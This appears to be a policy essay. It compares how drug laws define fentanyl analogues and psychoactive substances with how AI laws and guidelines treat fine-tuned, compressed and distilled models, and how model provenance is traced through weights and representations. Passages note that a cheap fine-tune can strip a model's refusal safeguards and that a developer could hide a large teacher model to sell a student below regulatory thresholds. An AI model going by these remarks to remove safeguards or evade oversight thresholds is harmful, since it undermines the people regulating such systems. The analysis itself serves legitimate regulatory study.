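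3. Lay the structure over fentanyl's and mark every difference.
4. Look for each difference in the list. A difference that is not there takes the compound outside the class.

Four real compounds show how this works.

| Compound | Differences from fentanyl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mirfentanil | A pyrazine ring replaces the aniline ring (D), and a furan-based acyl group replaces propionyl (E) | In the class |
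| Carfentanil | An ester group on the piperidine ring (C) | Fits the description, but schedule II names it |
| Benzylfentanyl | The chain of the phenethyl group is one carbon shorter | Outside, because no paragraph covers a shorter chain |
| Thenylfentanyl | The same shorter chain, and a thiophene ring replaces the benzene ring (A) | Outside, because the list covers only one of the two changes |

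The DEA deliberately left out the last two. According to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, the agency temporarily listed both in 1985 because they resembled controlled drugs, then removed them in 1986 because there was no evidence of abuse potential. Drafters of a class definition can thus exclude molecules they already know are harmless.

Under this definition, prosecutors don't have to persuade a jury that two structures are "substantially similar". Brisson, who also argued for class bans on other synthetic drugs, expected a simple laboratory test to show whether a substance was banned, and noted that prosecutors would no longer have to prove that it was intended for human consumption. The Attorney General may publish a list of class members for guidance, but a compound that fits the description is illegal even if it isn't on the list.

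The class is large because the changes can be combined. With only four versions of each of the five changes, and the option of leaving each part alone, there would be 5^5 − 1 = 3,124 compounds. GAO said the class could include thousands of compounds, many of which nobody has made.

### What tests of class members found

Forensic laboratories identified 27 members of the class between 2017 and 2019, and the DEA asked the federal health department to evaluate 16 of them individually. By March 2021 the department had finished 15. GAO reports that all 15 activated opioid receptors and had a high potential for abuse.

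The fifteen-out-of-fifteen result is good evidence about the members of the class that reach the street, but very weak evidence about the thousands that don't. The DEA noticed these compounds because dealers were selling them, and dealers have little reason to sell a powder that does nothing.

Later evidence was more mixed. In *The Overdose Crisis*, Throckmorton (2021) told Congress on behalf of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that data on effects or harms existed for fewer than 30 members of the class. The agency had found that some of those studied did not activate the mu-opioid receptor, through which fentanyl acts, but he did not say how many. The National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), in its own testimony at the same hearing, also titled *The Overdose Crisis*, named mirfentanil as a member with low abuse liability and AT-202, a possible painkiller, as a member that researchers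 expect to have low abuse liability too.

Some opioids block the effects of others. Officials gave naloxone and naltrexone as examples, but both belong to the morphine-like family rather than the fentanyl class, so they are not evidence that the fentanyl class contains a blocker. Still, they show that a small structural change can turn an opioid into an antidote, which is a good reason to test fentanyl's relatives before assuming they are dangerous.

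The DEA chose to define drugs by structure even though it knew that structure is an imperfect guide to effect. Its officials told GAO that adding an effect requirement would leave the status of each new substance uncertain until someone had tested it. Health officials replied that such a requirement would reduce the need to release harmless substances from control later. Congress had already combined structure and effect in a 2012 law on synthetic imitations of cannabis, under which a drug must both belong to one of five structural classes and act on the cannabinoid receptor.

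The FDA concluded that it could not make the usual scientific finding for the fentanyl class as a whole, because the class is large, data are scarce and some members are inactive. The DEA needs that finding to schedule a drug permanently, but Congress does not, so legislation avoided the requirement.

### Research, removal and the supporters' reply

Scientists can still study schedule I drugs, but they need approval from their state, their institution and the DEA, and the FDA has normally reviewed each project. By GAO's count, the DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study members of the class in the first two years. This count excludes anyone the process deterred from applying. NIDA describes costly security requirements, repeated reviews and inconsistent official advice, and says some scientists gave up such work.

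The HALT Fentanyl Act makes some of this easier. Researchers who already have a schedule I or II registration can begin qualifying projects 30 days after notifying the Attorney General, and new applicants must get a decision or a formal challenge within 45 days. The faster route is for work that certain federal departments conduct or fund, and for drugs under an FDA investigational exemption. A company funding its own early laboratory research may not qualify.

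In 2021, the Biden administration proposed a quick procedure for removing substances from the class. The Justice Department would have had 90 days to release or downgrade a substance once health officials found that it had little potential for abuse. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the final Act has no such procedure. The ordinary process remains, but it is slow. GAO cites a court case in which the plaintiffs calculated that petitions to reclassify drugs took about nine years on average.

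Until that process ends, a person can go to prison for trafficking an inactive compound. The Act also extends mandatory minimum sentences to trafficking in large enough quantities of substances in the class. More than 100 civil rights groups had objected to this prospect, according to the chair's opening remarks at a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021). An alternative bill, the SAFE Act, would have let courts resentence people convicted over a substance that the government later released from control.

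Supporters answer that the ban is meant to stop people from making new drugs. Westlake (2025), an emergency physician who calls himself the policy's main architect, argued that nobody can die from a drug that was never created, or go to prison for trafficking it. Once every obvious variation is illegal, a chemist gains nothing by altering fentanyl slightly.

The evidence is consistent with this argument but doesn't establish it. Police encounters with fentanyl analogues that had no individual listing fell after 2018, but GAO did not determine why. It had only two years of data from after the ban, and China, a main source of these drugs, had imposed its own class controls in May 2019. Prosecutors made little use of the class, at least at first. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* records two sentences in the 2019 fiscal year and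 one in 2020. That is what one would expect if the drugs had disappeared, but prosecutors could also have been relying on the individual listings of other analogues.

Overdose deaths kept rising under the temporary ban, but this is weak evidence for opponents who cited it, because the totals include deaths from ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal. Federal health data for 2018 show that deaths involving fentanyl rose while deaths involving its analogues fell. Dealers may have gone back to ordinary fentanyl, in which case the ban could have reduced the use of analogues but saved few lives.

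The class also excludes nitazenes, another family of powerful synthetic opioids, because they have a different skeleton that no combination of the five changes can produce. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that structural bans in general miss drugs with similar effects but unrelated structures.

### The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016

British law has defined fentanyl analogues by their chemical structure since 1986, and the DEA based its own definition of the class on the British one. But by the 2010s, British shops were selling stimulants, sedatives and cannabis substitutes from many chemical families, and suppliers switched products whenever Parliament banned one. The Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, does not use chemical structure to define the substances it covers.

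The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 applies to any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", unless the substance is exempt. A substance has such an effect if it affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing their central nervous system. The definition includes no reference drug or minimum strength, and the prosecution does not have to show that the substance is harmful.

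On its own, this definition would cover beer and coffee. The Act therefore exempts alcohol, caffeine, nicotine and tobacco products, medicinal products and ordinary food, along with drugs that older laws already control. It makes separate exceptions for health professionals and approved researchers.

The offences narrow the law further. They cover production, supply, import, export, and possession with intent to supply, while simple possession is a crime only in prisons and other places of custody. A supplier is guilty only if he knew or suspected, or should have known or suspected, that the substance was psychoactive, and also knew that someone was likely to consume it for that effect or was reckless about whether they would. Glue can intoxicate people who inhale it, but a hardware shop that sells it to a carpenter commits no offence. This requirement about the seller's state of mind is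 largely why such a broad definition is tolerable.

To prove the effect, a laboratory first identifies the substance. For a familiar drug, an expert can rely on published research and reports from users. For a new one, scientists can test on cells in a dish whether it activates or blocks the receptors through which known drugs work. The expert must then infer from the results what the drug would do to a person, a step that a class definition does not require.

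Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, caused the first serious trouble in court. It alters people's mental state, but it is also an anaesthetic, and medicinal products are exempt. In August 2017, prosecutions at crown courts in Southwark and Taunton collapsed because of this exemption. The Court of Appeal ruled later that year in *R v Chapman* that canisters meant for recreational use were not medicinal products. The same gas could therefore be exempt in a hospital and illegal to sell at a festival. In 2023, the government listed nitrous oxide under the older Misuse of Drugs Act, which also made it a crime to possess the gas for recreational use.

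"Poppers", or alkyl nitrites, showed that the definition was unclear about indirect effects. They cause a brief rush by relaxing blood vessels. The government's expert advisers concluded in 2016 that such an indirect effect did not count, and ministers accepted the advice. In *R v Rochester* (2018), another nitrous oxide case, the Court of Appeal took the view that an indirect effect could count. This cast doubt on the legal status of poppers, which shops had continued to sell openly.

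The Home Office's November 2018 review of the Act found that open sale in shops had largely ended and that use among adults in England and Wales had fallen from 0.7% in the year before the Act to 0.4% afterwards. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, new substances kept appearing, and synthetic cannabinoids remained common among homeless people and prisoners. The review compared the periods before and after the Act, with no similar country as a control. The government had also banned a large group of synthetic cannabinoids under the older law in December 2016, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to the Act. The end of open sale is easiest to attribute to the Act, because it gave the police a direct way to stop shops from selling these products.

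### The three approaches compared

| | Analogue Act | Fentanyl class | Psychoactive Substances Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty before the act | Low where chemists disagree about similarity | High: a chemist can check a structure before making the drug | High for familiar intoxicants, lower for untested substances and indirect effects |
| Reach over new products | Relatives of any schedule I or II drug, if the effect is also similar or claimed to be | Only the listed changes to one drug | Any new psychoactive substance |
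| Innocent items caught | Few, because structure, effect and intended consumption all matter | Inactive and medically useful members | Very many without the exemptions and the rule on the seller's knowledge |
| Cost of proof | High, with experts on structure and effect in each trial | Low: identify the molecule | Moderate: identify the substance and show its effect |

The fentanyl class is the only one of the three that would have given the defendants in *Forbes* a clear answer from a diagram. It does this by moving the difficult judgment from the trial to the drafting of the statute. If the drafters include a harmless compound, every court must apply the ban to it until someone amends the schedule. Under the Analogue Act, a jury can still acquit if the prosecution fails to prove a similar effect.

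Parts of this trade-off would arise with any technology. If a rule draws a precise technical boundary, honest makers can tell whether it covers their products, but evaders can also see what to change. American law used to define tobacco products as those made or derived from tobacco, so companies began selling nicotine made in a laboratory, and Congress extended the FDA's authority to cover it in 2022. Some companies now sell chemicals that imitate nicotine, which the new wording does not clearly cover. A definition based on effect is much harder to design around, but it also covers accepted products and so needs exemptions, which lawyers then argue about, as they did over nitrous oxide.

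Other advantages of the fentanyl class depend on chemistry. Every sample of a pure compound has the same structure, and competent laboratories will draw it the same way. Fentanyl's relatives share a skeleton with named positions, so a statute can list which parts may change and how. Decades of opioid research also give chemists some basis for predicting which changes will preserve the drug's effect, though these predictions sometimes fail. Engineers can record a neural network's weights just as exactly, but a class definition also needs a reason to believe that everything it covers is likely to be dangerous.

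## Copies, fine-tunes and distilled models as derivatives

American drug law treats some substances as steroids because they are derived from a listed steroid, even if they don't resemble it. Several AI laws and bills likewise apply to models made from a covered model. They have to specify how much a model must change before it counts as a new one, and most measure the change by the compute used to make it.

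### Descent and similarity

Whether one model is a derivative of another depends on how it was made, not on how similar the two are. If someone fine-tuned R, the covered model in the earlier table, until it was good only for translating medical records, the result would be a derivative of R even though it behaved quite differently. Models C and E are not derivatives of R, although C shares its architecture and E matches its performance.

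A model can descend from R through its weights, as A and B do, or through its outputs, as D does. Descent can also be mixed or partial, since developers can average the weights of several models, or build a larger model around a smaller one's weights and train the added parts. Descent through outputs has no natural limit, because chatbots' answers are now spread across the public web and almost any new language model trained on web text learns a little from earlier models. A law therefore needs a cut-off, or nearly every model will count as a derivative of another model.

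### SB 1047's two categories

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, divided modified models into two groups. The final text, which appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. A fine-tune of a covered model became a *new* covered model if it took at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The bill also defined a "covered model derivative" as any of these:

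- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with later modifications unrelated to fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

The categories determined who was responsible. Anyone whose fine-tune was large enough to create a new covered model took on all of a developer's duties. The original model's developer remained responsible for derivatives and had to take reasonable care that they would not cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Before training the original model, that developer also needed a written plan for testing the risks of later modifications.

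The $10 million floor in the third item left a gap. When the legislature was considering the bill, a common estimate put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million. At that price, B's fine-tuning, which used 4×10^24 FLOP, cost about $4 million. That is too little compute to make B a new covered model and too little money to make it a derivative under the third item. Since $10 million buys 10^25 FLOP at the same price, the third item would have covered only fine-tunes between 10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOP. If the price of compute fell by two-thirds, 3×10^25 FLOP would cost $10 million and the third item would cover nothing.

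The drafters probably did not intend this. An earlier version of the bill, analysed in a California State Assembly committee, set the threshold for new covered models at 3×10^25 FLOP with no cost floor. Adding a floor there makes sense because it spares people who make cheap fine-tunes from a developer's duties. Repeating it in the definition of a derivative means that fine-tunes below the floor are neither new covered models nor derivatives. A prosecutor could have argued that they fell under the fourth item, since almost every model in use runs with other software, but this would have required an unusually broad reading of "copy". R's developer would still have had to plan for changes like B, because the bill's definition of post-training modification included fine-tuning of any size.

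A compressed copy fits the second item fairly well. The bill defined a modification as a change to a model's *capabilities*, and an ideal compression wouldn't change them. But a court would have been unlikely to exempt a compressed copy, since the bill covered even unmodified copies.

D falls outside the list because every item begins with a copy of a covered model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests that the items on modifications and combined software could have included distillation. That might work for a student model built on R's own weights, but D has new weights and a different architecture.

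### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, but does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

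The threshold is one third of R's 2×10^26 FLOP, or about 6.7×10^25 FLOP. B's fine-tuning took 4×10^24 FLOP, or 2% of R's compute, so its maker would have needed nearly 17 times as much to reach the threshold. A's maker did little or no training and is even further below it.

The Commission explains why it chose a share instead of a fixed number. For many large language models, training compute is roughly

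C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Fine-tuning the same model on D′ tokens takes about 6 × P × D′, so the modifier's share of the original compute is simply D′/D. A fixed number would be easier to exceed with a large model than with a small one, even if both modifiers used the same data. With a share, the size of the model cancels out.

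By the same formula, if R has a trillion parameters, its developer trained it on about 33 trillion tokens. A modifier would have to process more than 11 trillion tokens to become a provider, far more than most people who adapt a model to one field would ever use. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of a legal threshold. This is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP (one third of 10^25) for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3×10^22 FLOP (one third of 10^23) for other general-purpose models.

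This changes the result for B. R's training compute is far above 10^25 FLOP, so the fallback threshold is 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and B's 4×10^24 exceeds it. B's maker is not a provider if R's developer publishes its compute figure, but may be one if the developer keeps it secret and there is no basis for an estimate. The fallback threshold is 20 times lower than the ordinary one here, because R's compute is 20 times 10^25 FLOP. A modifier who wants to avoid the duties therefore has good reason to estimate the original model's training compute, and the Commission accepts such estimates with a 30% margin of error.

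Someone who becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate those risks, and report serious incidents. Their documentation duties cover only the modification. The Commission justifies the risk duties by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, although the guidelines do not say so explicitly.

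The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Commission promises to assess individual cases. But its *General FAQ* states the test more firmly, saying that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

### How the European rules count distillation

D is a new model rather than a modified R, so its maker is a provider regardless of the one-third rule. D's own training took 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the 10^25 threshold, so the Act presumes that D poses systemic risk without requiring proof that D learned from R.

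The origin of D's training data would matter if D were smaller. Under the guidelines, a developer need not count the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, but it must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including examples it discarded. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. The exemption also prevents every model trained on web data from counting as a derivative.

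Suppose D's maker had used only 9×10^24 FLOP for training. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a trillion-parameter R would use about 2×10^24 FLOP to produce a trillion tokens. The total would be 1.1×10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If D's maker generated ten trillion tokens and kept the best trillion, generation alone would take 2×10^25 FLOP.

Counting the compute used to train R would make the rule much stricter. Any model trained on R's answers would start with a total of 2×10^26 FLOP, even a tiny one that could only correct spelling. The present rule avoids this, but it leaves out most of the computation that made R's answers worth copying.

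When a developer merges several models or starts training from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute behind those weights toward the new model's total. B's total therefore includes R's 2×10^26 FLOP, because B inherits R's weights, while the only compute D's total includes from R is what was used to generate R's answers.

### New York's deleted distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act had a distillation clause when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. She made her signature conditional on changes, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the clause. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes the new definition of a frontier model as a nearly verbatim copy of the one in California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act). The amended New York law takes effect on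 1 January 2027.

The original clause, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher had exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute cost, and its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The act defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

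To meet this definition, a model had to both learn from a covered model and have similar capabilities. A weak model trained on R's answers would not have qualified, nor would E, which matches R but learned nothing from it. D would have qualified, since it is smaller than R, scores close to it and cost about $20 million at the price used above. But the act did not specify how close the capabilities had to be. It also excluded students as large as their teachers, and arguably those that learned by reinforcement, where the teacher grades the student's attempts instead of giving it answers to imitate. A student of D would also have been excluded, because the clause applied only to models distilled from a teacher above the main thresholds.

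The clause was narrower still in practice, because the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning a person who had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. D's maker had spent $20 million, so unless it had trained other frontier models, it would have owed no duties under the act even though D was a frontier model. The clause therefore mainly affected companies that were already large, including those that distilled their own flagship models into cheaper ones.

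The definition would have applied with or without permission, both to a company that distilled its own model and to an outsider who did so with a rival's answers, collected through ordinary customer accounts. The outsider would have had an obvious reason to hide the source of its data. If it did, a regulator would have needed the teacher's usage logs or some trace of R in D's answers.

The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". D used 2×10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold, so it is no longer covered.

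B's total is 2.04×10^26 FLOP if R's original run counts, which would make B a frontier model. The phrase "the developer" leaves some doubt about whether that run counts, because another company paid for it. B's maker has a better argument from the definition of a frontier *developer*, which requires the developer itself to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, B's maker used only 4×10^24 FLOP, so B could be a frontier model whose maker has no duties. In any case, most of the heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

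The New York and California definitions add together the compute used at each stage, which closes a gap in SB 1047. Suppose a company trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and later fine-tunes it with another 2×10^25. The total is 1.1×10^26, so both definitions cover the model. SB 1047 probably would not have covered it, because its fine-tuning rules applied only if the starting model was already covered. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether doing so makes them subject to the law.

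### Where the 15% and tenfold figures come from

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning toward a compute threshold only if it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They made the proposal because President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Their figure comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. These formulas predict a model's test loss, a measure of its error on text it has not seen. They take loss to be proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, and estimate that loss varies by about 1% from chance alone. They therefore require a fall of about 2% to be 95% confident that a model has really improved. The compute must then rise by a factor of

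0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

By the same formula, the Commission's one third would reduce loss by about 4%, and B's 2% would reduce it by only 0.3%. But the cut-off depends heavily on the exponent. It would be about 22% with an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.15, and about 11% with 0.2.

A larger problem is that the formula describes general training on broad data, whereas people usually fine-tune on data chosen for a particular task. A 2% fall in average loss is the smallest improvement a researcher could detect on this measure. It does not show that the model has a new ability, and a model can gain one with little change in average loss. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of models that improved on tests, especially narrow ones, after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute. They also mention UL2R, a method that reportedly drastically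 improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

They offer two remedies for "model reuse", their term for distillation, kickstarting and reincarnation. Kickstarting uses trained agents to teach a new one that may surpass them, and reincarnation uses earlier agents to speed up the training of a later one. A regulator could cover every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or could lower the threshold for students by up to a factor of ten, to as low as 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

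The evidence for "up to tenfold" mixes several quantities:

| Example | Reported difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher | Model size |
| DistilBERT | 40% smaller than its teacher | Model size |
| Orca | About 10 times less than ChatGPT | Compute |
| MiniMA | 50 times less compute in distilling it from a larger model | Compute |
| MiniLLM | 60% less compute than ordinary training for the same performance | Compute at equal performance |
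| A kickstarted agent | 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch | Training steps |
| Reincarnated agents | 10 to 15 times less to match the earlier agent, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it | Compute |

A regulator needs to know how much compute distillation saves in reaching a given level of performance. A student model that is ten times smaller than its teacher doesn't show this if it also performs worse. Among the language-model results in the table, only the MiniLLM experiments measure the saving at equal performance. They found a saving of 60%, which means distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2.5. The kickstarting and reincarnation results also compare models at equal performance, but they come from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, and may not carry over to language models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that such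 estimates rely on experiments that were not designed to measure compute savings.

Whether D is covered depends on the factor. If the American threshold is ten times lower for distilled models, it is 10^25 FLOP, and D exceeds it with 2×10^25. If the threshold is 2.5 times lower, it is 4×10^25, and D is below it. Under the other proposed remedy, D is covered at any size because its teacher, R, is above 10^26.

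That remedy would also address a trick they describe, in which a company trains a large teacher, never releases it, and sells only a student below the threshold. The New York definition already covers part of this scheme, although the student would still be outside the law. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, released or not, and large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally.

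They consider both remedies practical because fewer than 20 organisations were known to have developed models above 10^25 FLOP in December 2024. They concede that the number could grow quickly, since reusing existing models takes few resources and a team of six made Orca. The Commission adopted neither remedy in its guidelines, which came out later in 2025.

### The rules applied to A, B and D

The table assumes that compute costs $1 million per 10^24 FLOP.

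| Rule | A: compressed copy | B: fine-tune, 4×10^24 FLOP | D: distilled model, 2×10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Derivative | Neither a new covered model nor clearly a derivative ($4 million is below the $10 million floor) | Not covered |
| Commission guidelines | Maker not a provider | 2% of R's compute, so maker not a provider, but 4×10^24 exceeds the fallback of 3.3×10^24 | Presumed systemic risk, because D exceeds 10^25 by itself |
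| RAISE Act's 2025 distillation clause | Does not apply | Does not apply | Frontier model ($20 million is above the $5 million floor) |
| Amended RAISE Act and SB 53 | Probably a frontier model through R's compute, but the maker used too little to be a frontier developer | Total of 2.04×10^26, with the same result as for A | Below 10^26, so not covered |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | No fine-tuning to count | 2% is below 15%, so the fine-tuning does not count, though R's compute alone exceeds 10^26 | Covered by the tenfold adjustment or through its teacher |

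No rule in the table clearly places new duties on B's maker unless R's compute is unknown. For R, 15% of the original compute happens to equal SB 1047's threshold for a new covered model, 3×10^25 FLOP. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the 15% rule would set the threshold at 1.5×10^26 FLOP, while SB 1047's would remain at 3×10^25 FLOP.

### A small fine-tune can still be dangerous

A compute share measures how much training a modifier did, which is only loosely related to how much more dangerous the model became. General training takes most of the compute and gives a model most of its broad abilities, which fine-tuning then steers. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that small fine-tunes are unimportant, citing research that found fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. The same finding can support the opposite conclusion, because if R already has most of the knowledge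 needed for a harmful task, a little training may be enough to make that knowledge usable.

Removing safeguards raises the same problem. Developers commonly use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This takes a small share of the total compute, and there is no reason to expect that removing the behaviour takes more. SB 1047's definition of a post-training modification specifically included removing safeguards. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning sometimes uses less than 0.01% of the original training compute. For R, that is less than 2×10^22 FLOP, or about $20,000 at the price above. A 15% cut-off is more than 1,500 times that amount.

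A lower threshold for sensitive training data can solve this only if it applies to the modification by itself. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. B's fine-tuning used 40 times as much compute, but the threshold would not have applied to B, because virology papers are text rather than sequences and because most of B's total training was R's general training.

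The Commission's underlying standard suits B better than its compute test does, because a significant change in systemic risk can make someone a provider and the one-third share is only an indication. The Commission could, in principle, treat a small but dangerous fine-tune as an exception. But its maker would have little warning, because the FAQ says that duties arise only above one third.

### Why most rules leave small fine-tunes alone

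Most modified models are harmless, and there are too many for a regulator to examine them all. In December 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. If everyone who modified a model legally counted as a developer, a student who adapted Llama to a minority language would need a risk assessment and a compliance plan.

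That student would also struggle to write them. The original developer knows what went into the model and has usually tested it, but a small modifier often knows only what it added. The Commission therefore limits a new provider's documentation duties to the modification. High cut-offs restrict the heavier duties to organisations with the money to meet them. Fine-tuning a model at the 10^26 threshold with 15% of its original training compute would cost about $15 million, which few individuals or research groups could afford.

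These are good reasons not to place a developer's full duties on everyone who fine-tunes a model, but weaker reasons to ignore the resulting models. A law could leave ordinary fine-tunes unrestricted and still restrict the few that add a specified dangerous ability or remove safeguards. Identifying those few would require evidence of what the modified model can do or what its maker intended, because the amount of compute used would not be enough to identify them.

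Leaving responsibility with the original developer works best if that developer controls access to the model. A company that lets customers fine-tune R on its own servers can inspect their data, test the result and withdraw it. If the company has published R's weights, B's maker can work privately, and the company may never learn that B exists. SB 1047 reflected this limit by requiring developers to be able to shut down a derivative only if they controlled it.

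## Similarity of architecture and weights

The rules on derivatives depend on how someone made a model, which outsiders often cannot find out. A similarity test needs only the finished models. The Analogue Act begins by comparing chemical structures, but a neural network has no single counterpart to a chemical structure. The candidates are its architecture, its weights, its internal representations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) and its training recipe.

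### Architecture

Two architectures match if they have the same number of layers, of the same kinds and widths, connected in the same way. This is the easiest comparison to make. Developers who publish a model's weights normally publish the specification too, because nobody could run the model without it. A regulator could require other developers to disclose theirs.

A shared architecture is very weak evidence that two models are otherwise similar. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. Developers trained six of them from scratch, and the rest are fine-tunes of those six. Restricting every model with R's architecture would be like banning every molecule that contains fentanyl's piperidine ring, including ordinary medicines.

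A mismatch in architecture is also weak evidence that two models are unrelated. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning, or removing parts of, Llama 3.1 8B, which left the smaller model with 28 layers instead of 32 and fewer units in each.

### Weights

The weights are the closest thing to a full structural formula, since together with the architecture they determine what the model computes. The simplest measure treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers, u and v, and calculates their cosine similarity:

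cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in u. The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 if the lists have nothing to do with each other. The examiner needs both sets of weights, and the layers must be the same size.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a score of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a compressed copy of it, but only 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape. The gap is wide because the lists of weights being compared are long. For two unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero, the cosine is typically about 1/√n. The paper's tool samples about half a million weights of each type, so chance alone would produce scores of around 0.0014.

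A low score is harder to interpret. Suppose a small network takes a number x and passes it to two hidden units, which are the intermediate steps between input and output. One unit computes max(0, 2x) and the other max(0, −x). The output is twice the first result plus the second:

f(x) = 2 × max(0, 2x) + 1 × max(0, −x).

The weights into the units are 2 and −1, and the weights out of them are 2 and 1, which gives the list (2, −1, 2, 1). Swapping the units along with their weights changes the list to (−1, 2, 1, 2) but not the function, because the order of addition doesn't matter. Both versions give 4 when x is 1, and 2 when x is −2. Yet the cosine similarity of the two lists is (−2 − 2 + 2 + 2)/10 = 0, as if the networks were unrelated.

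A real layer has thousands of hidden units, which can be reordered along with their weights in a vast number of ways without changing what the model computes, so a difference in weights does not prove that two models are different. Chemists avoid this problem because their naming rules identify the same structure regardless of how someone numbers the atoms. An examiner can reduce the problem for neural networks by matching each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other before comparing weights.

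### Internal representations

An examiner can also give both models the same inputs and compare the values of their hidden units. In practice, this requires the weights or the developer's cooperation.

The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for its common linear form:

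CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

X is a table of the first model's hidden values, with one row per input, one column per unit, and each column's average subtracted. Y is the corresponding table for the second model, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

A second table for each model can record how alike its responses to every pair of inputs are. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two models' second tables. These tables have a row and a column for each input, so the models can have different widths and the order of their units doesn't matter. In the small network above, the inputs 1, −2 and −1 produce the hidden values (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1). Swapping the units changes these to (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 0) but doesn't change how alike they are to one another, so CKA is 1 even though the cosine similarity of the weights is 0.

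*REEF* (2024) uses CKA to trace the origin of language models. According to *ImF* (2025), the method withstands fine-tuning, pruning, merging and the reordering of units. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reran REEF on 34 public models using 200 test inputs. REEF ranked the correct origin first in 15 of 22 searches and among the top three in 21.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared seven methods on small models of known ancestry. It scored each method by how often it rated a related pair as more similar than an unrelated pair, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cosine similarity of weights scored 1 in both sets of experiments, while CKA scored 0.83 and 0.86. One likely reason for CKA's lower scores is that networks trained on similar data respond to it in similar ways, even if they have different origins. Similar representations are therefore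 weaker evidence of common origin than similar weights, although they may reveal more about what the models do.

### Training recipe

The recipe includes the training data, the learning algorithm, its settings and the amount of compute. Comparing recipes requires the developers' records, because a finished model provides only partial evidence of its recipe. Two large models trained in the same way should have similar abilities, so the recipe seems a promising substitute for chemical structure.

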